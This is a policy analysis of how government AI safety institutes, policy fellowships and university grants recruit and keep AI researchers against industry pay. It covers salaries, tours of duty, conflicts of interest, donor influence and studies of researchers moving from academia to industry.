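AISI's workload is growing. De Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), which AISI published on 30 November, warns about AI systems that help to build their successors. According to Inc. Russia, AISI plans within weeks to draft voluntary industry standards on monitoring advanced models, risk management and openness about automated research. Press accounts of the letter do not cover AISI's own staffing.

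10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* announced that Burnham has also offered AISI's expertise to other countries and to companies that want independent evaluations of their models. Researchers may find this exciting because it gives them more influence, but it also adds to a tired team's workload unless AISI hires more people.

### The American and European institutes

The closest American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and had a budget of about $10 million a year, an eighth of AISI's, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). McAleese estimated its staff at ten in 2025.

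Its budget keeps it small more than federal pay rules do. US civil servants' salaries were usually capped at $195,200 in 2025, or about £146,000, almost the same as AISI's cap. The government can pay more for a small number of critical posts. But if each employee cost $300,000 a year with benefits and office space, $10 million would pay for only 33 people and leave nothing for computing power. Raising the salary cap without increasing the budget would mean even fewer staff.

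The US government has ways to avoid its slow hiring procedures. Direct hire authority lets an agency appoint certain specialists without the usual ranking of candidates. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets a university or nonprofit lend someone to an agency for up to two years, extendable to four. The person keeps their original job and can keep its salary, so the scheme suits professors well, but it doesn't cover staff at AI companies.

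CAISI's main disadvantage is job insecurity. In early 2025 the Trump administration dismissed many probationary employees (recent hires with little job protection), including some at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. A new institute is especially vulnerable to such cuts because most of its staff are recent hires. The first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left that February. Researchers choosing between government and company jobs will remember those dismissals, and generous pay can't fully make up for the fear of losing the job within a year.

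McAleese counted about 50 relevant staff at the European AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The office has hired many of its specialists as contract agents, who can normally work for the Commission for no more than six years. Pay for graduate-level contract agents starts at roughly €4,000 a month. EU staff pay a special EU tax instead of national income tax, and those who move to Brussels from abroad usually get a further 16%, so the salary is worth more than it first appears. This is a respectable wage for a junior researcher, but it is well below what AISI pays experienced ones.

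Contract agents also normally have to be EU citizens, which excludes many of the American, British and Indian researchers AISI can hire. Unlike AISI, the AI Office can use the EU's AI Act to demand information from developers of general-purpose models and fine those that break the rules. Researchers frustrated by relying on companies' voluntary cooperation might accept lower pay to work with those powers.

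### Are tours of duty good enough?

AISI initially recruited people with the expectation that they would leave. Its old advertisement for Levels 4 to 6 offered temporary posts, loans and secondments of 12 to 24 months. People on loan or secondment work for AISI while keeping a job elsewhere. Rajkumar stayed in the civil service for two years, and Irving spent a little over two at AISI.

This arrangement makes the pay gap less of an obstacle, because many researchers who would refuse to earn £145,000 for the rest of their careers would accept it for two years. People who arrive from companies also know how developers currently build and test their models. A career official would struggle to acquire this knowledge, and it goes out of date quickly. Irving thinks few places offer someone early in their career a better combination of public mission, technical research and experienced mentors.

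The costs depend heavily on how long people stay. Suppose each newcomer to a team of 100 takes six months to become fully useful. If people stay for two years on average, the team must hire 50 replacements a year, and a quarter of its members are still learning at any time. If they stay for four years, it needs 25 replacements a year, and only an eighth are still learning. AISI could therefore gain more from persuading people to stay for a third and fourth year than from a small increase in starting pay.

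Some knowledge takes more than two years to build. Staff who have tested several generations of models can tell when a result is surprising, and officials trust advisers who have been right before. Irving says AISI has won more freedom from government rules over time by producing results. Constant turnover among researchers would make that freedom harder to keep, unless permanent managers and officials remembered how AISI had won it.

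Critics also worry that temporary staff will go easy on companies they hope to join. AISI's test results show little sign of this. The New York Times reports that AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and its red team, which simulates attacks on models, broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Testers may even have a career incentive to be tough, because finding a serious flaw is a good way to impress a company's security team.

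Favouritism could take less visible forms, however. A researcher might soften the wording of a report, choose a less embarrassing question or agree too readily to keep a result private. Since AISI doesn't publish much of its work, outsiders would have trouble noticing. AISI also depends on companies for early access to models, so it would have a reason to stay on good terms with them even if every employee had a job for life.

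Owning shares in AI companies creates a more direct conflict. Ian Hogarth, who co-founded AISI and now chairs it, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining AISI. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023, and in May 2026 the New York Times reported that it could soon be worth $900 billion. At that valuation, a stake held since early 2023 could be worth more than 200 times as much, before dilution from new shares. Hogarth called his choice "expensive" but right.

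Anthropic's early employees now pose the same problem for AISI on a larger scale. They can afford to work for £145,000 and know more about the company's models than almost any other recruits, but many own Anthropic shares, which could lose value if AISI found a serious flaw. AISI could require them to sell, although restrictions on selling after the listing would delay that for some. It could also have them test only other companies' systems, but then they might benefit from making a rival look bad.

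The UK government's business appointment rules let departments impose conditions on civil servants who leave for outside jobs, including a waiting period before they start. A wait of a few months between testing a company's models and working for that company would reduce a researcher's temptation to please it. A two-year wait would be a severe penalty in a field where skills date quickly, and might deter good researchers from joining AISI. Paying people during a short wait would cost less than losing them as recruits, and would make the rule easier to defend to someone giving up a company salary.

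## Do policy fellowships lead to careers in public service?

Policy fellowships seem to bring people into government who would otherwise have worked elsewhere. *Getting Your Foot in the Door* (Linos, Sciepura and Wall, 2025) studied four American public-sector programmes and found that fellows were 30 percentage points more likely to hold a government job the following year than finalists who were not selected. None of the four programmes specialises in AI. Nearly all the evidence on fellowships that recruit AI experts comes from the fellowships themselves.

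### Five fellowships and what they pay

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington nonprofit, places specialists in AI and biotechnology in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. Horizon pays them, but the host directs their work. According to the call for the 2027 class in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), fellows train part-time from January to March, approach possible hosts in April and May, and usually start in the summer. Most receive more than one offer. Junior fellows can work only at think tanks, not in government. Horizon reported in a job advertisement that it had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and was adding 35 in 2026.

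TechCongress, another nonprofit, places technologists only in Congress. They help write legislation and prepare hearings, according to an advertisement carried by America's Future (2026). TechCongress gives its stipend amounts in *Apply to Our Fellowship Programs* and the size of its 2026 class in *Where They're Serving*. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has sent scientists and engineers into government for more than 50 years. Its 2024–25 class of 281 (AAAS, *Program History*) was several times larger than the Horizon and TechCongress classes combined.

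The federal government directly employs U.S. Digital Corps fellows, who are early-career technologists on two-year terms. *Celebrating the largest-ever U.S. Digital Corps graduating cohort* (Kuang, 2026) describes projects such as a faster database of medical papers and closer oversight of organ transplants. This is useful public work, but little of it concerns AI safety.

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy nonprofit, supports fellows outside government who develop AI safety proposals, including on how agencies should evaluate advanced models before using them. FAS's *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026) reports 3,700 applicants for its 2026 class, far more than the 2,203 who applied to MATS for summer 2026, so AI policy has plenty of interested people. But the hiring managers MATS interviewed thought newcomers learned more about government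 from a placement than from working on a policy project alone.

The table gives annual rates of pay, and dashes mark missing figures. The outcomes are the schemes' own.

| Fellowship | Employer or payer | Length | Pay | Recent class | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Horizon | 6 or 12 months, renewable | $78,000, $130,000 or at least $190,000 | 35 in 2026 | Over 90% in policy or government |
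| TechCongress | TechCongress | 10 months for early-career fellows | $73,500 or $96,720 | 15 in 2026 | 30 of 123 became congressional staff |
| AAAS | AAAS, partly with federal money | 1 year | — | 281 in 2024–25 | About half stayed in policy |
| U.S. Digital Corps | Federal government | 2 years | — | 71 finished in 2026 | 87% stayed in government |
| FAS AI safety fellowship | FAS | — | — | — | — |

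Horizon adds $17,000 towards benefits. Its middle rate of $130,000 is about £97,500, slightly more than AISI pays at Level 4. The senior rate is close to the usual cap on federal salaries, so a senior fellow who takes a permanent government job may get no pay rise and could face a cut.

### What the schemes report about their alumni

The Digital Corps has the clearest evidence of fellows staying in government. Kuang, who directs it, reports that 87% of the 2026 graduates, or about 62 people, are continuing in full-time government roles. Their agencies already employ them and know their work, which makes keeping them much easier than recruiting someone new. But he counted them at graduation, and some may leave within a year.

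Horizon's figure of more than 90% covers a wider range of jobs. It combines full-time roles in policy and government, so it may count an alumnus at a think tank the same as one at the State Department. Evaluators interviewed several fellows for Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an assessment written for donors. All of them felt Horizon had influenced their decision to enter public service, and everyone who had finished the fellowship by then had stayed on. Founders Pledge still thought it was too early to be confident about the effect on their careers.

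TechCongress uses a much narrower measure, the share of fellows who become full-time congressional staff. According to its *Fellowship Recruitment and Selections*, 30 of the 123 fellows it had placed by 2025 had done so. That is 24%, or about 28% excluding the 14 who started that year. TechCongress had hoped that a third of its newer fellows would become full-time staff. The measure leaves out alumni who moved to federal agencies or nonprofits, so it understates how many stayed in public-interest work.

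Joel Burke worked at an AI start-up before becoming a TechCongress fellow in 2022. TechCongress placed him with a Republican congressman, and he also worked on AI legislation for Senator Mike Rounds. He later joined Mozilla, a technology company owned by a nonprofit foundation, to work on AI policy and other subjects. Whether he has left public-interest work depends on how one classifies Mozilla.

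According to AAAS's *Alumni Career & Peer Support Resources*, about half of the fellows in each class stay in policy, a quarter return to their previous field and a quarter try something new. A scientist who goes back to a university has left policy but still works for a public-interest employer. None of the schemes' figures shows how many alumni joined AI companies.

### Fellows compared with finalists

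Linos and colleagues used a comparison group, which the schemes' own figures lack. They followed 2,141 people from 17 cohorts through public career profiles, covering up to ten years before each person applied and nine years afterwards. Some had become fellows, and the rest had reached the last stage of selection but had not received an offer or a placement.

The study used difference-in-differences, which measures how much each group's rate of government employment changed after the fellowship, then subtracts the finalists' change from the fellows' change. If fellows had always been somewhat more likely to work in government, that constant difference cancels out. The method assumes that the two groups' rates would have changed similarly without the fellowship.

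The gap of 30 percentage points shrank over time but was still statistically significant eight years after the fellowship began. Fellows and finalists were about equally likely to be employed, so the fellowships mainly changed where people worked. But 57% of the finalists worked in government at some point, so many of the fellows would probably have done so without the fellowship.

The estimate could be too high. Some finalists had qualified for a programme but never took up a placement, perhaps because they had found a better-paid job. If so, the comparison partly reflects their existing preference for other work.

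Public-interest employers as a whole also benefit less than government does. Finalists were 12 points more likely than fellows to work in education or academia, 7 points more likely to work in professional services such as consulting, and 6 points more likely to work elsewhere in the private sector. Universities and schools therefore account for about half of this difference, and many of them are public-interest employers too.

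AI experts have better-paid alternatives than most people who apply for public-sector fellowships. A fellowship might therefore change their careers more, by bringing in people who would otherwise have joined companies, or its effect might fade sooner as they leave for company jobs. Horizon and TechCongress could find out which by tracking their finalists in the same way, preferably together, since each has few alumni.

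Government has also become a less dependable employer since most of these people applied. In early 2025 President Trump ordered the closure of the Presidential Management Fellows Program, one of the four in the study. The director of the AAAS fellowships wrote that federal disruption was affecting current fellows, the incoming class and alumni (AAAS, 2025).

### Why fellows leave

Many fellows in Congress leave because there is no permanent job for them. Travis Moore, who founded TechCongress, said that two-thirds of its fellows wanted to stay on but just under a third could (Bordelon, 2023, *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*). Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, told Bordelon that technology fellows typically leave within a year or two, which makes it almost impossible for lawmakers to build lasting expertise.

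Higher fellowship stipends wouldn't help an office hire a permanent adviser if it has no money for the post. Where a post exists, pay becomes the obstacle to filling it. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* points out that Congress could not match the salaries and shares that AI companies offer.

Knodel, Balakrishnan and Chambers (2025), in *Shaping a Profession, Building a Community*, describe similar problems outside government, among "public interest technologists" who bring technical knowledge to nonprofits and advocacy groups. They interviewed 11 senior people in 2021 and in 2023 discussed the results with a group of 20, including eight of the original 11.

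The paper relies mainly on earlier reports about pay, which found that nonprofits struggle to match private-sector salaries and career prospects. Its participants spoke more about what happens after someone accepts the job. One said there was still no good model for people who wanted to do this work for life, and asked, "Where do you go after?" The 20 participants agreed that the lack of incentives, rewards and recognised measures of success was a major obstacle. A small organisation may have only one technical post, so someone who has mastered it has to leave to be promoted.

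Employers often don't know what to do with a technologist. Some expect one person to handle everything from office IT to software design. Others put technical staff in a separate team that gives advice when asked but has little influence on decisions. The Center for Democracy and Technology, the nonprofit that ran the study, once kept its own technologists in one team but later spread them among its policy teams. This change costs little and seems sensible for any office that hires an AI expert.

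Isolation makes the work harder. One interviewee said it was "incredibly difficult to learn and grow" without contact with others in the field. A fellow who is the only AI expert in a senator's office could have the same difficulty. Fellowships help by bringing people in as a group and introducing them to alumni, but a permanent employee who didn't come through a fellowship may not have that network.

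Knodel and colleagues acknowledge that their study included nobody who had left the field, so it can't show which of these problems matters most. The interviewees had stayed for at least ten years, and some for more than 25. They probably minded low pay less than the people who left.

### How an outside body can pay someone in government

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets nonprofits place fellows in federal agencies, just as it lets universities lend them professors, as the Partnership for Public Service's *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Hiring and Placement* explains. The agency and the outside employer negotiate how to share the cost, according to AcqNotes, a reference site on government purchasing. A nonprofit can therefore pay a fellow's whole salary while the agency directs the work.

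An AI company can't lend staff under this law, but a nonprofit that takes money from one may be able to. Federal regulations (eCFR) require the nonprofit to submit its founding documents, bylaws and proof of nonprofit status, and to show that one of its main functions is providing advice, research, education or similar services to governments or universities. They don't specifically require a list of donors. Since 1997, agencies have decided which nonprofits qualify, according to OPM, the federal personnel office.

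In October 2023, Politico reported that the Act also covers fellows on Capitol Hill. But the regulations describe assignments to federal agencies, and fellows in Congress also have to follow House and Senate ethics rules.

Fellows paid by an outside organisation aren't always privately funded. AAAS ran fellowships at the US Agency for International Development from 2018 to 2022 under a contract with the agency, according to an AAAS report on them. Bordelon found that AAAS's main programme got most of its money from the federal government, science foundations and nonprofits.

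### Do donors buy influence?

Politico's article, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, started a dispute about who pays for AI fellows. It reported that Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was funding more than a dozen AI fellows and had set aside nearly $3 million for Horizon's first class. The three senators leading work on AI legislation for Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another fellow had gone straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require companies to get a licence to develop advanced AI.

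Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that the fellows would shift lawmakers' attention from existing harms such as bias and misinformation to speculative catastrophes. She also thought licensing would protect the leading companies from competition. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic. But there is some evidence against a financial motive. Moskovitz promised to put any return on that investment into philanthropy, and Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had publicly opposed licensing.

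AAAS's AI fellows had a more direct link to the industry. In December 2023, Bordelon reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had provided about 35% of the money for six AI fellows in Senate offices. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who advised OpenAI, had proposed the program and asked friends at the companies for donations. Tim Stretton, of the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, compared this to large banks paying for staff who work on the Banking Committee.

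AAAS replied that the companies had no say in who became a fellow or where they worked. Horizon says that it doesn't screen applicants for their views on AI risk or send them to particular offices, and that hosts direct the fellows' work. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* found that Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Some fellows have published essays arguing against apocalyptic claims about AI.

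These replies address concerns about control better than concerns about selection. Open Philanthropy wrote in a 2022 document that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in catastrophic risks, though it also said it valued ideological diversity. A donor who pays for AI and biosecurity experts can also influence which subjects an understaffed office takes up, without giving anyone instructions.

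In a more recent example reported by the Washington Examiner, Senator Jim Banks, who hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. Many effective altruists, members of a philanthropic movement with close ties to Horizon's early funders, support limits on chip exports to China. Banks's office didn't respond when asked if the fellow had helped shape the bill. These connections are a reason to ask about the fellow's role, but they aren't evidence that a donor told the fellow what to write. Donors also have conflicting interests, since Nvidia, which helped pay for the AAAS fellows, sells the chips that the bill would restrict.

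David Skaggs, a former congressman who chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, called for full disclosure of where fellows come from. Horizon lists fellows and their placements on its website, but its director didn't answer when Politico asked how much of its money still came from Open Philanthropy. If fellowships published every large donor and the amount given, a senator could consider their funding when assigning work to fellows.

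Stretton would go further and stop fellows from working on issues in which their funders have a policy interest. This would keep company-funded fellows away from AI bills, but it would also exclude most fellows whose funders care about AI safety from that work, even though their knowledge of AI is the reason for placing them. TechCongress refuses corporate money and is wary of applicants who want to work only on AI. This makes it more independent but less useful to a funder who wants AI safety specialists in government.

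Congress could avoid the problem by paying for its own experts. Its Office of Technology Assessment cost $22 million a year by the time it closed in 1995. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation told Transformer that an equivalent today would cost closer to $100 million. Kosar thinks few politicians will argue for spending more on congressional staff, because voters often assume Congress already has too many.

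## Do grants and university posts keep AI researchers out of industry?

Universities employed just over half of America's AI researchers in 2001 and about a third in 2019. Young researchers are the most likely to leave for industry, and many of the grants meant to keep them are for doctoral students or academics in their first permanent post. These grants make university work more attractive, but most do little to raise pay. Studies of who leaves don't separate people with such grants from people without them.

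### How many have left

Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that 21% of new AI PhD graduates from North American universities went into industry in 2004, and almost 70% in 2020. Their figures come from the Taulbee survey, in which computing departments report where their graduates went. The survey counts first jobs, so a graduate who spends two years as a postdoc and then joins Google counts as having stayed in academia.

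*The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) found a smaller shift across computer science as a whole. The study matched authors from 89 conferences with online career profiles, covering about 150,000 people worldwide. Among those with doctorates, the share working in academia three years after graduating fell from about 61% in 2005 to 47% in 2020. Over the same period, the share at six large technology firms (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta and Microsoft) rose from 5% to 11%.

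The two results are compatible. Companies want AI specialists more than they want most other computer scientists, and people who publish at conferences are probably more interested in academic careers than the average graduate. OpenAI and Anthropic are also not among the six firms.

Neither source shows how many established academics leave. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) comes closer by linking the publications of 42,000 American AI researchers to payroll records held by the Census Bureau. These records include people who have stopped publishing, whom studies based only on papers miss. About 2.2% of AI researchers in academia left each year around 2010, rising to 3.4% by the early 2020s. Among those under 40, the rate rose from about 4.4% in 2010 to 6.6% in 2021. Roughly 70% of leavers stayed in industry over the next five years, so a substantial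 minority may have come back.

In these rates, "academia" includes doctoral students and part-time teachers, so the rates don't measure faculty departures alone. A student who graduates and joins Google counts as leaving. "Industry" covers any employer outside higher education, so a researcher who left Berkeley for the nonprofit METR would count as moving to industry while remaining in public-interest work. The payroll data end in 2021, before ChatGPT and the largest pay offers.

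Most of the recent increase came from moves to big, old companies. After 2017, the share of young academics leaving each year for firms with at least 1,000 employees and 20 years in business rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while moves to other firms stayed flat. Akcigit and colleagues connect this to Google's 2017 invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which favoured companies with a lot of data and computing power. But Google turned 20 in 2018, so part of the increase may only reflect its being counted as an older firm. That can't explain all of the increase, because moves to other firms would then have fallen.

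### Are young stars 100 times more likely to leave?

*The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAlex, an open database of publications, to study moves to industry. It found that young, highly cited researchers at leading institutions were the most likely to go. Sanders and Schneier (2026) cite an estimate from that study in their *Nature* essay, *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future*. A heavily cited researcher with about five years' experience was 100 times as likely to leave for industry within a year as someone with ten years' experience and average citations. The estimate comes from a statistical model based on nearly seven million papers.

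The two groups differ in both career stage and citations, so the figure of 100 doesn't apply to young researchers in general or to highly cited researchers in general. It also doesn't show how likely anyone is to leave. If one in 2,000 average veterans left each year, a rate 100 times higher would mean that only 5% of young, highly cited researchers left each year.

Miserocchi and colleagues have better evidence that academic success itself leads people out of academia. They followed about 18,000 people who first submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the leading AI conferences, between 2017 and 2020. Because ICLR publishes reviews of both accepted and rejected papers, they could compare accepted authors with rejected ones who had similar reviewers' scores, backgrounds and job histories.

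Having a paper accepted raised an author's chance of moving to one of the six big firms by about three percentage points after one year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the next two years. The effect was largest for students and postdocs. Acceptance made male students more likely to join a top firm and female students more likely to get a tenure-track post, which can become permanent. The method assumes that similar accepted and rejected authors would otherwise have had similar careers, which is reasonable for papers near the borderline but can't be proved.

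Grants meant to keep academics in universities can also help them leave. A grant that helps a student get a paper into ICLR also makes that student more likely to join Google. The grant may still be worthwhile because the public gets the paper, but to keep the student in academia, it has to improve university life enough to outweigh the job offers it helps attract.

### What longer funding pays for

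Fellowships of a few months mostly help people enter AI safety. Longer awards are meant to make an academic career secure enough, or well enough equipped, to compete with a company job. The table gives the terms of five longer awards. One of these, a salary supplement, has closed to new applicants but is a good example of its type.

| Type of support | Example | What it pays | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
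| Doctoral fellowship | Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship, from the Future of Life Institute | Tuition, a $40,000 annual stipend and a $10,000 research fund | 5 years |
| Early-career award | AI2050 Early Career Fellowship, from Schmidt Sciences | About $300,000 per fellow in the first round | Usually 2 or 3 years |
| Research fellowship | Turing AI Acceleration Fellowship, from UK Research and Innovation | £20 million among 15 fellows | 5 years |
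| Salary supplement | Royal Society Wolfson Research Merit Award | Usually £10,000 to £30,000 a year on top of salary | Up to 5 years |
| Chair | Canada CIFAR AI Chair, from the Canadian research organisation CIFAR | Research funding for academics linked to one of three national AI institutes | 5 years, renewable |

The Buterin fellowship, for students working on existential risks from AI, is the only one of the five devoted to AI safety. A sister scheme pays postdocs $80,000 a year. A student with five years of guaranteed funding doesn't depend on a supervisor's next grant and can study questions that no company would fund. But Anthropic's fellowship has paid as much in under 11 weeks as the Buterin fellowship pays a student in a year. The Buterin doctoral fellowship also ends just as companies become most interested in the student.

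*Reversing the Computing Research Workforce Shortfall* (Hambrusch, Pollock and colleagues, 2025) argues that doctoral funding arrives too late. Many students take an internship in the summer before their final year, then accept a full-time offer from the same company before they have thought about graduate school. Between 2010 and 2023, the number of American students finishing a computing degree each year grew by more than 65,000, while the number finishing a doctorate grew by only 433.

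They propose a national fellowship that would recruit students before that internship, give them two years of research with a mentor, and pay for a doctorate if they pursued one. The timing makes sense, and it would cost little to find out whether early research experience changes students' plans. But this is only a proposal, put forward for the Computing Research Association, whose members would benefit from it.

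AI safety may not need more doctoral applicants. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments and says that academia "is not hurting for students", according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. If she is right, early recruitment would help the field less than supporting people who already have doctorates and can supervise others.

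Early-career awards such as the AI2050 and Turing fellowships mainly provide money for research, including staff, equipment and time away from teaching. The 15 Turing fellows received an average of £1.3 million each, or about £267,000 a year. That can run a small research group for five years, but it is only a third of the average salary at OpenAI's UK subsidiary, excluding shares. The award therefore has to appeal to people who care more about leading their own group than about becoming rich.

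A salary supplement addresses the pay gap directly. The Royal Society set up the Wolfson award to help British universities attract or keep outstanding scientists, and its largest usual supplement, £30,000 a year, is a substantial addition to a professor's pay. How much of the gap it closes depends on what the professor could earn elsewhere. Akcigit and colleagues found that AI researchers who moved to industry between 2004 and 2018 earned about 63% more than similar people who moved between universities. On that basis, someone earning £80,000 at a university could expect about £50,000 more from a company, and the supplement would cover three-fifths of the difference. It would be negligible compared with the offers that top researchers receive today.

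University chairs can last much longer. For an endowed chair, a donor gives a university a sum to invest, and the returns pay the professor's salary or research costs indefinitely. A $5 million gift that yields 4% provides $200,000 a year. Canada's AI chairs are instead renewable grants, so their holders depend on continued government funding. These chairs still last longer and are more predictable than most research grants, which matters to a professor taking on doctoral students for five years.

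### Sharing a professor with a company

AI researchers can hold a funded chair or professorship and still work in industry. Doina Precup held a Canada CIFAR AI Chair and a professorship at McGill University while leading Google DeepMind's Montreal office. Yann LeCun went part-time at New York University but kept his professorship when he became the first director of Meta's AI research laboratory. Such joint posts have no standard terms, so the two employers have to agree on how to divide the professor's time and pay, who owns any inventions, and whether students may work on the company's problems.

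A university that shares a professor with a company still has someone to teach and supervise doctoral students one or two days a week. The professor gets a company salary and access to the company's computers while keeping a permanent academic job. Fei-Fei Li had a simpler arrangement in which she took leave from Stanford to lead AI at Google Cloud and later returned.

AI companies may have become less willing to let researchers keep university posts. OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta often let established academics do so at least part-time before ChatGPT was released, according to Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025). Some professors told Fortune that nothing had changed, but one at New York University said that competition for talent had made the arrangement rarer. Companies that now treat their results as trade secrets also have a reason to object to employees working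 part-time in university labs that share their research openly.

Akcigit and colleagues found in payroll records that the share of academic AI researchers with more than one job rose slightly, from 9.9% in 2001–2016 to 11.5% in 2017–2021. The share of their earnings from second jobs in industry rose from 6.3% to 7.6%. Both measures are too low because the records leave out consulting fees that researchers earn as contractors.

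A joint post with an AI company is good for a university that would otherwise lose the professor completely, but worse for one whose professor would have stayed full-time. It also suits some kinds of safety research better than others. A professor who works part-time at DeepMind can teach students how to train large models, but can't give a government an independent opinion on DeepMind's safety claims.

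### Would the award holders have stayed anyway?

The studies of departures compare researchers by age, citations and publications, but they don't identify who held awards. Counting how many fellows are still professors wouldn't show whether the awards kept them in academia, because selection panels prefer people already committed to academic research.

As with short fellowships, a fair test would compare applicants who narrowly won funding with those who narrowly missed out. Funders could use payroll or tax records, as Akcigit and colleagues did, to see who still worked at a university several years later. Career profiles would be cheaper but would miss people who don't keep them up to date.

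The comparison would be more useful two or three years after the award ends. Someone who has to stay at a university to receive a five-year award will probably still be there in year four, which shows that the money was enough to keep them there during the award but not that it changed their career. An evaluator should also record part-time company jobs, because otherwise Precup would count as a simple success.

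No single scheme is likely to be large enough to show whether awards keep researchers in universities. Suppose 6.6% of unsuccessful applicants leave universities each year, the rate Akcigit and colleagues found for researchers under 40, and an award halves that. After five years, 71% of the unsuccessful applicants and 85% of the award holders would remain. A study would need about 145 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting that difference, nearly ten times the number of Turing Acceleration Fellows. Established academics leave less often than students, so a study of professors would need even more people. Canada has appointed more than 120 AI chairs, but only some of them won narrowly, so funders would have to pool their records.

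### Competing on mission instead of pay

Sanders, a data scientist, and Schneier, a security expert, think universities would be wrong to copy the companies by paying fortunes to individuals. They say the practice rests on a myth of the lone genius, when important science is mostly the work of teams. They cite a study of papers from 1900 to 2011 that found larger groups of authors consistently had more impact. They would rather spend money on strong institutions, which can outlast any one researcher and don't leave important decisions to a single person.

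The evidence about teams is weaker than it looks because successful scientists attract money and collaborators, so large teams may partly reflect their leaders' ability. The companies also hire stars to direct teams rather than work alone. Google DeepMind, which Sanders and Schneier admire for its work on protein structures, pays very well. Their argument works better as advice to universities, which couldn't outbid the companies anyway.

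They recommend spreading pay more evenly by raising doctoral stipends and postdoc salaries while limiting raises for famous professors. This would direct money to the age group most likely to leave, but not much. If a department denied five professors a raise of $50,000 each and divided the savings among 100 students and postdocs, each would get $2,500 a year. That would help with rent but change few decisions about company jobs, and the department could lose a professor who supervises ten of them.

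Sanders and Schneier also want universities to make more of what companies can't easily offer, such as intellectual freedom and public recognition. They cite research showing that companies can hire scientists for about 20% less if the job allows them to publish. The 63% premium that Akcigit and colleagues measured puts university salaries about 39% below company salaries, so freedom to publish would make up roughly half the difference for an average researcher. It would make up a quarter for someone in the top 1%, where academic pay was about 80% lower in 2021.

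Their most practical suggestion is that universities give credit in promotion decisions to academics who advise governments, maintain free software or explain their research to the public. A lecturer who spends two years testing models at AISI may return with few papers, and a promotion committee that counts only papers will treat those years as wasted. Changing that rule would cost almost nothing and would make it easier for academics to work temporarily in government.

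Sanders and Schneier point to Apertus as a model for publicly minded research. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre built this language model and released it with its code and data. They aimed to make it trustworthy for businesses and public administration without trying to match the most powerful company models. The project shows that universities can still build large models together, but Sanders and Schneier don't address whether working on it has persuaded anyone to turn down a company job. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021) offers a little support for their emphasis on networks. Among researchers whose papers had similar impact, those with closer ties to the research community were slightly less likely to leave for industry.

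Bharat Chandar, an economist at Stanford, and Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, chose not to work at AI companies. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (2026), they warn that knowledge of advanced AI is becoming concentrated in what they call the "Silicon Tower". Company staff use models months ahead of those the public can try, and AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days' work for each day worked by the median OpenAI researcher. Friends and colleagues of both men have left universities for the companies. They argue that if professors and students keep leaving, society could lose the expertise it needs to govern what the companies build.

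That is a good reason for some experts to stay outside the companies, but it also gives each individual a reason to join one. By Chandar and Frazier's own account, people inside the companies know more about the latest systems, so an academic who stays at a university will find it harder to keep up. An economist or a lawyer can do a lot of useful work without seeing an unreleased model, but an interpretability researcher may not be able to. The argument for staying will persuade more people if companies or governments give academics access to advanced models.

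### Do researchers who leave still spread knowledge?

Some researchers still contribute to public science after moving to a company, either by publishing or by working with former colleagues. Miserocchi and colleagues cite research suggesting that professors can keep producing high-quality work when they collaborate with industry. In their own data, researchers who moved to the top firms produced more highly cited AI papers afterwards, but their highly cited work in the rest of computer science declined.

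But researchers who join top firms publish much less overall. Miserocchi and colleagues compared them with people who took tenure-track jobs. Five years later, those at the firms were publishing about 57% fewer papers in total and 46% fewer on AI. By a rough calculation, the public loses about 1,050 AI papers a year and nearly 2,000 in other areas of computing. The estimate may be too high if people hoping for a company job publish unusually fast beforehand, or too low if those who left would otherwise have kept increasing their output.

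Akcigit and colleagues got a similar result from different data. They compared academics who moved to industry with those who moved to another university. Three years after the move, those who had joined industry were publishing 64% fewer papers a year and obtaining about six times as many patents. Patents spread some knowledge because they are public, but they also restrict who can use it.

The effect on students is mixed. High company salaries have probably helped to attract the extra 65,000 Americans a year who now finish computing degrees. Few of them go on to research training, and those who do need someone to teach them. Gofman and Jin, whose work Miserocchi and colleagues summarise, found that when technology firms hired AI professors away, students at their former universities started fewer companies. Starting a company differs from doing safety research, but both depend on learning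 from people who know the subject well. A professor who has left for Google may still publish papers that students can read, but is no longer available to supervise their theses.

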